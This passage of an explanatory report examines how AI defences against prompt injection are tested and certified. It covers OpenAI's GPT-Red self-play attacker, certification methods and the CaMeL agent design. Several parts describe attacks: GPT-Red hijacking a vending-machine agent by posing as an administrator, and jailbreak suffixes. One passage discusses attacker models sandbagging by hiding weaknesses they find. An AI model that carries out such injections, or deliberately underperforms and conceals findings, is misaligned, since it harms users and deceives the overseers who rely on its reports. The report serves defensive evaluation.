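OpenAI built GPT-Red by training an attacker and a group of defending models against one another, a method called self-play. The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. In each round, it received a scenario and a goal, such as getting an agent to send private data to an outside address. It could change one thing the agent would read, for instance a search result or the body of an email. It could also test drafts on the defending model and revise them based on its responses.

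Automated checks rejected any final attack that broke the threat model. Attacks that passed were then tested on the defender. The attacker earned a reward if the defender carried out the hidden order, and the defender earned one if it resisted and completed its original task. Training adjusted both models after each round, so once the defender had learned to resist one trick, the attacker had to find another.

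In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded the attacker for finding the weakness of each. The run used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for the company's recent commercial models.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people in scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, none of which had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and people did in 13%. GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on the target probably explains some of this advantage. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test attacks first. OpenAI also cautions that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that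 GPT-Red would never try.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside the test scenarios. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which sets prices and talks to customers. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. In one successful message, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator.

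OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported much lower success rates against it.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | How many succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, in the competition scenarios | just under 4% of attempts |
| Attacks that people had written for the competition, replayed | none |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios kept out of training | from 11% to almost half, depending on the test |

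In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack into the chat to override the developer's instructions. The mail agent faces indirect injections, which arrive inside someone else's message, so the 0.05% figure doesn't apply to it. The figure of just under 4% is more relevant, and it is nearly 80 times as high. OpenAI says real attackers would succeed less often, because the test left out the protections that surround the model in its products. Some of the successes in the last row may also be scoring errors.

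The replayed human attacks show how misleading an old test can be. They came from the same competition scenarios that GPT-Red attacked, but if OpenAI had used only the human attacks, it would have reported that none succeeded.

### What GPT-Red's failures prove

GPT-Red's two headline success rates are weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust than they look, because they cover different kinds of attack and are counted differently. Its indirect attacks succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, a vulnerable model, while its direct attacks succeeded in 0.05% of attempts against GPT-5.6. A like-for-like comparison still shows a large improvement, since GPT-Red's indirect attacks in the competition scenarios also became much less successful from one model to the next.

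A bigger difficulty is that GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. To judge how much a failed attack proves, an outsider needs to know how often GPT-Red would break GPT-5.6 if GPT-5.6 were still unsafe. GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.1 doesn't show this, because GPT-5.1 wasn't trained on its attacks. That training removes the weaknesses GPT-Red is good at finding but may leave others, so GPT-5.6 could have many other weaknesses and still resist GPT-Red almost as well as if it had none.

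This happened in Go, where a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of training beat all eight earlier attackers, then lost 42% of its games to an attacker trained against it. GPT-Red is like those earlier attackers because OpenAI trained it against models up to GPT-5.5. It can adjust an attack after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds, so it is a better test than a fixed list of attacks, but using it is not the same as training a new attacker against GPT-5.6.

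In a smaller experiment with language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defender against an attacker in a similar way, with mixed results. The attacker used in training succeeded 11.3% of the time. Two outside methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, but a third, which uses the model's internals to find effective strings of text, succeeded 25.3% of the time. The training had helped against all of them. The third method, for example, had succeeded 61.6% of the time against the original model. But a developer who reported only the figure for its own attacker would have understated the highest success rate by more than half.

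Outsiders can't check the results by running GPT-Red themselves, because OpenAI keeps it internal. The company has a good reason, since releasing GPT-Red would give everyone a powerful tool for attacking other systems. But outsiders then have to rely on OpenAI's account of how thoroughly GPT-Red was used to search for attacks, which settings it used and what counted as a success.

GPT-Red's successes are much easier to interpret. It found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, and each attack shows that the model it broke was vulnerable, regardless of how OpenAI trained GPT-Red.

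### Evidence that would count for more

An attacker's failures would be more convincing if it had played no part in training the target. The developer would freeze the finished model before someone trained a new attacker against it. If the developer then used the results to improve the model, the improved version would need another new attacker, because the old result would no longer apply. Training new attackers takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment in Go, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences, so a developer will be tempted to use less on the attacker.

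OpenAI did part of this. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some scenarios out of training, including all those involving agents that write software. In these tests, shown in the last row of the table, between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded. Those figures are better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% figure, although all the stronger attacks came from GPT-Red.

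Several independent attackers would be better than one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for agents trained by trial and error, using 432 versions of one attacking method that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against each defence barely overlapped with the strongest 5% against the others. An attacker that did well against one defence was therefore a poor test of the rest. Attackers built by different teams from different models should differ more than these did. GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from the same company and the same family of models, so they may well miss some of the same things.

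It would also help to test one frozen target against attackers from weak to strong, and plot their success rate against their skill and computing power. Suppose people get a file out of the mail agent in 1% of scenarios, an ordinary AI model in 4% and a specially trained one in 15%. Even though people almost always fail, the trend suggests that a better attacker would succeed more often. If all of them fail, even with ten times the computing power, the agent looks considerably safer.

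Such a graph should include more than one attacker at each level, because an attacker can stop finding new weaknesses while many remain. OpenAI had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. Both models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks as it used more computing power. A tester with only GPT-5.5 might have concluded from the plateau that the remaining scenarios were secure.

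### Extending the curve to stronger attackers

Even the best attacker available today may be weaker than the one an outsider worries about. A stronger attacker's success rate could be estimated by extending the curve beyond the strongest attacker tested, as Panfilov and colleagues did for human attackers. But their strongest attacker scored only about 62% on the exam, and both columns of the forecast table assume attackers stronger than that. They did check the curve on commercial models that they had not used to fit it, and it predicted success rates well. However, all of those models were more capable than every attacker in the study, so the check shows that the curve can predict how weak attackers do against stronger targets, but not how stronger attackers would do, which is what the outsider needs to know.

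Exam scores also become less useful near the top of the scale. By the formula, the step from 99% to 99.9% is about as large as the step from 90% to 99%, but nobody can measure the step from 99% to 99.9% if even 1% of the exam's official answers are wrong. A superhuman attacker could therefore be far more capable than the best human and get about the same score.

A new discovery can also break a trend suddenly. Before 2022, a graph of how often KataGo lost to human players of increasing strength would have stayed near zero up to the world's best players. Extending the line would have suggested that even stronger players would rarely win. Then an amateur who knew about the ring attack won more than 90% of his games against it.

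The attacker's success does not rise smoothly with computing power either. According to Gleave and colleagues, the ring attacker took 200 million training steps to reliably beat KataGo playing without search, and another 300 million to reliably beat it at 4,096 visits. It then learned to beat even stronger versions with little extra training data. A tester whose budget ran out at 400 million steps would have seen an attacker that could beat the weaker program but not yet the superhuman one, and could not have known how close the attacker was to succeeding.

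Attackers can also all miss the same weakness, which makes the whole curve too low. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the KataGo from their nine-round experiment. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and then stopped improving. The ninth attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, where extrapolating from the separate attacker's results would have suggested that KataGo was practically unbeatable. Panfilov and colleagues similarly found that stronger attack methods moved the whole curve for language models. New methods may arrive faster in future because AI systems have begun to design attack algorithms, as in the 2026 project Claudini.

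Finally, an attacking model might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Panfilov and colleagues list this among the growing problems for automated testing. In the simplest case, safety training makes the model refuse to attack or make only a weak attempt, which is why they removed the refusals from their attackers. More worryingly, an attacker might find a weakness and not report it. From outside, its results would look the same as those of an attacker that had found nothing.

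Planted weaknesses help here too, since an attacker that doesn't report easy ones is either weak or holding back. Reporting them all is less conclusive, because a capable attacker might recognise the planted weaknesses, report those, and withhold a real one. The more capable the attacker, the harder it is for people to rule this out.

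## What can a mathematical proof about a neural network guarantee?

A valid proof can show that no attack exists within a threat model, which testing can never do. The proof covers every input in a stated set, so it holds however skilled the attacker is.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show that testing can miss an error even in a small network. They let an attack change each pixel of a handwritten eight by up to a tenth of its range. The attack took 200 steps and was restarted from ten random points, but the network still classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

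Exhaustive search gives an exact answer but takes too long on large networks. Most certification methods are faster, but they either prove that an input is safe or give no answer, so an input without a proof may still be safe.

### Interval bounds

The simplest of these methods follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Consider a tiny network that takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and accepts the input if its score is positive:

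$$\text{score} = \text{ReLU}(2a - b) - 1$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is 0.5.

Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1, so that $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible value of $2a - b$ uses the smallest $a$ and the largest $b$, which gives $1.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$. The largest is $2.2 - 0.4 = 1.8$. ReLU changes neither, so the score lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This proves, without testing any inputs, that the score is positive for every permitted input.

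If the attacker can change each number by up to 0.2, the same steps put the score between −0.1 and 1.1, and the proof fails. In this case an attack exists, because $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.7$ give a score of −0.1. In a larger network, the calculated range often crosses zero even though no allowed change makes the score negative.

False alarms arise because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on one another. Suppose one layer of a network turns $p$ and $q$ into $p + q$ and $p - q$, and the next layer does the same to the results. The final values are $2p$ and $2q$. If $p$ and $q$ can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, the final values can vary by 0.2. But the interval method allows 0.2 after the first layer, treats the two results as unrelated, and allows 0.4 after the second. The range is twice as wide as it should be, and after twenty such layers it would be 1,024 times too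 wide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found, both in theory and in experiments, that the bounds loosen as a network gets deeper or wider, exponentially with depth and more slowly with width.

Developers can train a network so that its bounds are tight. Gowal and colleagues did this by penalising the network for the worst score those bounds allowed. They certified 92% of handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 of each pixel's range, and 32% of CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual limit of 8/255. On small versions of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, they certified only 6% at a limit of 1/255.

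Deep networks remain difficult even with this kind of training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, in line with other recent work. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true claim about those points that interval arithmetic can't prove.

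### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem of depth by treating the network as a black box. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. The proof applies to that label, not to the one the network gives the original image. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the network can be any size.

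Let $\sigma$ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The vote can't change if the attacker moves the image by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 99% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat" and 1% "dog", the two terms are about 2.33 and −2.33, which differ by 4.65 before rounding. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is $0.125 \times 4.65 = 0.58$.

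The formula comes from considering the worst possible network. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The attacker would do best if the "dog" copies were exactly those beyond a flat boundary at right angles to his push. Since only 1% of the original cloud lies beyond it, that boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of 0.58. He has to move the image that far before half the copies are labelled "dog". Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement helps him more, and that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

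In practice, a tester has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample of $n$ noisy copies. Even if all $n$ get the same label, the tester can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. This bound follows the same reasoning as the rule of three, and it caps the radius at $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table gives the cap for $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

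| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lowest plausible $p_A$ | Largest radius anyone can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy copies adds less to the certified radius than the one before. With $\sigma = 0.25$, certifying a radius of 2 would take about $10^{16}$ copies, even if the network gave the same answer for every copy. More noise increases the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify, but makes the images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy was 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

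The certificate is also only probably correct. With $\alpha = 0.001$, up to about ten in 10,000 certificates could be wrong through bad luck in sampling. But with 100,000 copies, lowering the chance of error to one in a million shrinks the largest radius only from 0.95 to 0.91.

### How much current methods certify

A third approach limits how quickly the network's output can change. In the tiny network above, the score never changes by more than 2.24 times the distance the input moves, so a score of 0.5 is safe against any move shorter than 0.22. The multiplier is called a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a limit for a deep network, but it is usually far too large to be useful.

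In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product stays at one. They trained networks of up to two billion parameters with these layers. Their certificates don't rely on sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make them wrong. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues (2019). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which a proof covers the stated distance.

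| Work | Images | Distance | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 37% | 57% |

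The 2026 network's guarantee is certain, but at a distance of 1 on ImageNet its certified accuracy is lower than smoothing achieved seven years earlier. Smoothing has since improved. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5. Some of the strongest methods first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which makes them slow. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) could not match them on ImageNet, but ran 9 to 12 times faster.

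Both accuracy columns matter to an outsider, because building a network for proofs makes it less accurate, and many of its correct answers still have no proof. The figures are also averages, and Jung and Szyller's canaries showed that the proved limit can be much smaller for some images than for most.

A model whose answers can be certified for only 41% of images can still be of some use, because each certificate applies to a single input. The operator can try to calculate a certificate for each image that arrives and act only on certified answers, though the system will then decline to answer much of the time. If a received image has a certified radius of 0.5, every image within that distance of it gets the same label. That includes the original image if an attacker moved it by less than 0.5.

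### Attacks outside the limit

The distances in the table are small. Cohen and colleagues explain that a distance of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by its full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps of brightness out of 255. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has about 150,000 colour values, so an attacker who spreads a distance of 1 evenly across them can move each by only about two-thirds of a step.

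Many changes that look harmless to a person are much larger. For example, if sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel changes its colour values by just five steps on average, the distance is at least 7.6, and a certificate for a distance of 1 doesn't apply.

The gap widens as the number of values in the input grows. To cover an attacker who can change every value by 8/255, a certificate needs a radius that grows with the square root of that number. The radius is 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, and 12.2 for the ImageNet photograph. Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies could certify a radius of 12.2 only if the noise had a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the full range of brightness.

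Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a large photograph stays recognisable under more noise than a small one, because its neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Averaging each block of four by four pixels, for example, cuts the noise to a quarter. This suggests that higher resolution alone need not make certification harder. But in the ImageNet example, the noise after averaging would still be 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most photographs would be hard to recognise. Interval bounds can handle a limit on each pixel directly, but this approach had achieved little by 2018, when Gowal and colleagues reached only 6% on ImageNet at an eighth of the usual limit.

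### Constant but wrong

Raising the limit far enough creates the opposite problem. A certificate proves that the label stays the same, which is desirable only if the right answer also stays the same.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a model of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of its range. They altered images by hand within that limit until people saw a different digit, such as a five instead of a three. The model agreed with people on only 12% of these images, no better than guessing. The certificate was still valid, because it guaranteed only that the model would keep its original answer, even if the alterations made that answer wrong.

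Hand-made alterations changed people's answers in 88% of cases when changes were limited to 0.4, but in only 26% when the limit was 0.3. This shows that a larger certified radius isn't always an improvement. It is not yet a practical objection to the certificates researchers produce for photographs, because those cover such tiny distances that a person would still see the same object.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure of distance that avoids this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure would put every picture of a three closer to other threes than to any five, so anyone who had it could always label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest picture with a known label. A developer would therefore have to solve the problem the model is meant to solve before they could state the ideal guarantee.

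### Certificates that rounding made false

Certification proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find inputs that changed a model's answer inside its certified radius. This worked on both linear classifiers and verified neural networks, even though the theorems were correct for exact arithmetic.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same flaw in a formally verified certifier. The false certificates he found on three ordinary models were harmless. They concerned distances of two millionths or less, and he found none among the test images when he searched at the models' normal limits.

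He then considered an attacker who controls the weights. The attacker adds a million to each value in the network's last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But the usual 32-bit format can store numbers near a million only in steps of 0.0625, so 1,000,000.123456 becomes 1,000,000.125. Subtracting the million then leaves 0.125 instead of 0.123456.

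Altering the digit model reduced its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 model, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them. This matters to outsiders because the developer supplies the weights, and a dishonest developer could alter them to get false certificates without tampering with the certifier.

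Rounding is the easiest of these limits to fix. Murray's own certifier allows for how far rounding can move the output, using a bound proved to hold at every point within the certified distance. It rejected every certificate he had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before release recovered most of them. His theory covers a simple type of network, so developers of other types would have to extend it before they could make the same claim.

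### Certificates for text

Certificates for language models have to limit what the attacker may change, although a real attacker can write anything. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) limits what the attacker may add. Suppose a safety filter flags a harmful request, but an attacker gets the request past the filter by adding up to 20 tokens of gibberish at the end. The paper's method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes the last token and runs it again, and so on up to 20 deletions. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of those versions is the original request, so the attack fails whatever the gibberish was.

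The proof is short, and applying it requires no attack tests. The method catches at least as many disguised requests as the filter catches undisguised ones. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that minimum was 92% of 520 harmful requests. The method also let through 97% of safe prompts.

The method has to check many more versions of a prompt if the attacker can put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. For a 100-token prompt, it needs 21 checks to cover an ending of up to 20 tokens, about 1,800 to cover a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and more than a billion to cover six tokens scattered through the prompt. When Kumar and colleagues tested shorter prompts with a small, fast filter, checking for up to six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

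The larger gap is that erase-and-check covers only text added to a request. If an attacker rewords the request instead, deleting parts of the prompt cannot recover the original. Most of Franco's successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 came from methods that wrote a new prompt for each request, and this certificate would not cover those attacks.

Other certificates allow the attacker to replace words. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) adapts smoothing to text by hiding random words, and certifies a model's answer against changes to a set percentage of the words in its input. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues applied smoothing to language models that detect harmful requests. They replaced random tokens, averaged the detector's verdicts over a million altered copies, and calculated how many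 tokens an attacker could change without escaping detection. For a detector built on GPT-4o, this number averaged 2.02 over 50 requests.

That is close to the largest guarantee anyone should want. Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens someone would have to replace before each request stopped being harmful, and the average was about three. A detector that still flagged the request after that would be wrong, like the model that kept classifying a five as a three. By this reckoning, the ideal certificate would cover an average of 2.12 replaced tokens. The method comes close to this on short requests, but 2.12 tokens is tiny compared with what an attacker can write.

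Even the figure of two tokens depends on a very sensitive detector, which flags a request if the averaged score exceeds 0.0046%. When Chen and colleagues raised that threshold to 10% in a set of typical cases, the average certified distance fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts, but did not independently measure how often it would flag harmless requests in general.

A very large certified distance can be just as uninformative. A detector that processes only the opening of a prompt has an infinite certified radius for added endings, because no ending can change its output. But an ending can change what the request means, as when someone asks for something dangerous and then adds that the model should refuse and explain the risks.

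Some certificates also rest on assumptions about the attacks. The proof for SmoothLLM, an early defence, assumed that an attack always fails once at least a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks, which is more realistic. But the guarantee then covers new attacks only if character changes disrupt them as easily as they disrupt the known ones, and a superhuman attacker would have strong reason to look for attacks that still work after more changes.

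Readers can easily mistake a measured attack success rate for a proven guarantee. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that a model resists changes to a limited number of tokens. They also report that their method cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is a test result that the proof does not cover.

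### The problem of specification

A proof needs an exact statement of which inputs it covers and what the system must do with them. For image classifiers, researchers have an imperfect but usable statement, which is that the label must stay the same for every image within a given distance of the original. But nobody has an agreed formal definition of "harmful".

Erase-and-check avoids this problem by relying on the filter to determine which prompts are harmful. Its theorem guarantees that if the filter flags a request, the whole method will flag the same request with extra tokens added. A filter that labelled every prompt harmful would get a perfect score, just like an agent that refuses every request. Kumar and colleagues therefore had to test safe prompts separately, and no theorem covers the method's performance on them.

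The same difficulty affects any attempt to certify a model's answers. Chen and colleagues describe how one could do this with a judge that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. If the judge is another neural network, the proof shows only that the judge marks the answers as safe, and an attack can fool both the judge and the model. Written rules would help instead with some harms, such as revealing a known password, but they would help less with a chemistry lesson that may be harmless when given to one reader and dangerous when given to another.

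"Hijacked" is even harder to define, because the mail agent is supposed to follow some of the requests it reads. As in the travel refund example, the right response to the same words depends on whether the sender is honest, so a rule based only on the text is not enough. A definition would have to include who sent the message, what the user wanted and what the sender was entitled to ask for.

The developer's actual claim, about where the agent may send files, is much easier to write down. But if the language model alone enforces it, the proof has to cover every message anyone could write, and none of the methods above comes close to that. If an ordinary program checks the address, the proof can be about that program instead.

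### Will AI-written proofs extend certification?

Some people expect AI to make it possible to certify more systems, because experts used to spend years writing formal proofs by hand and AI systems can now do much of that work. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so people can accept a proof without trusting its author, even if the author is a superhuman AI.

Murray, for example, developed the main ideas for his certifier in discussion with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and used both tools to write formal proofs for the proof checker Rocq. He then audited the definitions, the assumptions and the main theorem statements, which is far less work than writing every proof by hand. AI might also design networks that are easier to prove things about. Hu and colleagues' layers show how much the right design can help, and an AI could try many more designs than people can.

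Sceptics reply that writing proofs was never the main obstacle. No prover can prove a false statement, and the record of broken defences suggests that "no message can make this model misbehave" is false for most models. Even a true statement may have no proof short enough to find. A better prover could use methods other than intervals, but intervals would still have the limits that Mirman and colleagues showed.

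The sceptics' stronger point is that the checker confirms that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. Murray could audit his definitions because distance and rounding have short, standard ones. A formal definition of "harmful" might run to thousands of lines, and a human reader could easily miss a gap in it. If an AI wrote both the definition and the proof, it could have left the gap deliberately.

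Someone also has to show that the theorem applies to the software that runs. Murray's theory is machine-checked, but, as he acknowledges, the certifier he used in his experiments is a separate Python program with no formal proof. AI may make such gaps easier to close.

AI-written proofs will probably make it possible to certify larger networks, including the rounding in their arithmetic, for properties that people can state briefly, but they don't help when nobody can state the property. An outsider who receives such a proof should read the theorem first. If the theorem covers only changes to two tokens, or only a filter's verdict, then so does the guarantee, however long or ingenious the proof is.

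## Can security rest on ordinary software around the model instead?

Ordinary software can protect against harms that a program can recognise, such as a file going to the wrong address. The developer assumes that an attacker can fool the model, then proves that even a fooled model can't cause the harm. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison quotes a research paper's summary of the principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions".

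For the mail agent, the new claim is about the program $G$ that carries out the model's requests. If $L$ is the list of approved addresses, the developer has to prove that

$$\text{for every model output } y:\ \text{if } G(y) \text{ sends a file to } r, \text{ then } r \in L$$

The proof covers anything the model could output, including text that the attacker dictated, so the attacker's message doesn't appear in this statement. The model's size doesn't matter either, because the proof is about $G$, which can be a short program.

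But a fixed list is crude, because it would let the agent send the payroll to any customer whose address is on it. Researchers have therefore designed systems that can enforce finer rules.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, one of the leading designs. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains what CaMeL adds.

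Suppose an employee types "Send Maria the file she asked for in her last email". CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees only that sentence and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Maria")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which file does she want?", email)
address = ask_quarantined("What is her address?", email)
file    = fetch_file(name)
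send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line requires reading the email, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which can only return a value such as an address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its tags, so `address` counts as untrusted because it came from an email.
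4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy for sending mail might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the recipient is unknown, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

If Maria's email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox, the order has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards mail and the email can't add one. A hidden order could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Maria's. That would have defeated Willison's original design, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out, but CaMeL's policy check catches it. A hostile email could also make the quarantined model name the wrong file, and Maria would then receive something she shouldn't see. CaMeL can prevent that only if somebody has recorded who may read each file.

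According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the guarantee that hidden text can't redirect the task holds only if the quarantined model has no control over which steps run. This condition is hard for the mail agent to meet, because nobody types a request for each incoming message. The agent needs a standing plan that treats a complaint differently from a price enquiry, and it has to read the message to know which it is. An attacker can therefore choose among the actions in the plan, though he can't add a new one. The developer has to make sure each action is safe even when a hostile sender triggers it.

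### What the protection costs

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text that may contain prompt injections. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, two defences that adaptive attacks later broke. The paper describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

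*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a larger drop on the benchmark's banking tasks, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Without those checks, the plan is still fixed but an attacker can change the values that go into it, such as an address. An outsider should therefore check that a developer's figures for security and completed tasks come from the same settings.

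Some tasks are impossible under such a design. For example, an agent can't plan how to "do whatever this email asks" before reading the email. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the design-patterns paper's patterns deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which the paper presents as a worthwhile trade. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL's drawbacks should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

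Users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and people who face constant requests for approval start to approve everything. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. If an employee can approve an address that isn't on the list, the guarantee depends on that employee, and a superhuman attacker may be able to persuade them.

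### Gaps in CaMeL and an attempt to close them

CaMeL's security depends on its tags, and Garby and colleagues found two ways a secret can leak despite them. In the first, a program sets a marker to "rich" and clears it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the marker unchanged, so CaMeL doesn't tag it as secret. A later step that sends an email only if the marker is still set can then reveal whether the balance is high. The attacker doesn't write the program, so he would need one that happened to contain such steps.

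The second escape route is outside the interpreter, in ordinary code that retries after a policy blocks an action. Whether the policy blocks an action can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, the language CaMeL's plans are written in, because some of its features make programs hard to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks made before a program runs, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

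Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved that secrets can't influence public results, a property called noninterference. For any two secrets $s$ and $s'$ and any public result $o$,

$$P(o \mid s) = P(o \mid s')$$

The statement uses probabilities because a language model's output is partly random, and it makes an allowance for whether the program finishes. A useful agent can't always meet such a strict standard, as the calendar assistant showed, so the language permits exceptions to it. Each exception must be an explicit step in the program, where an auditor can find it.

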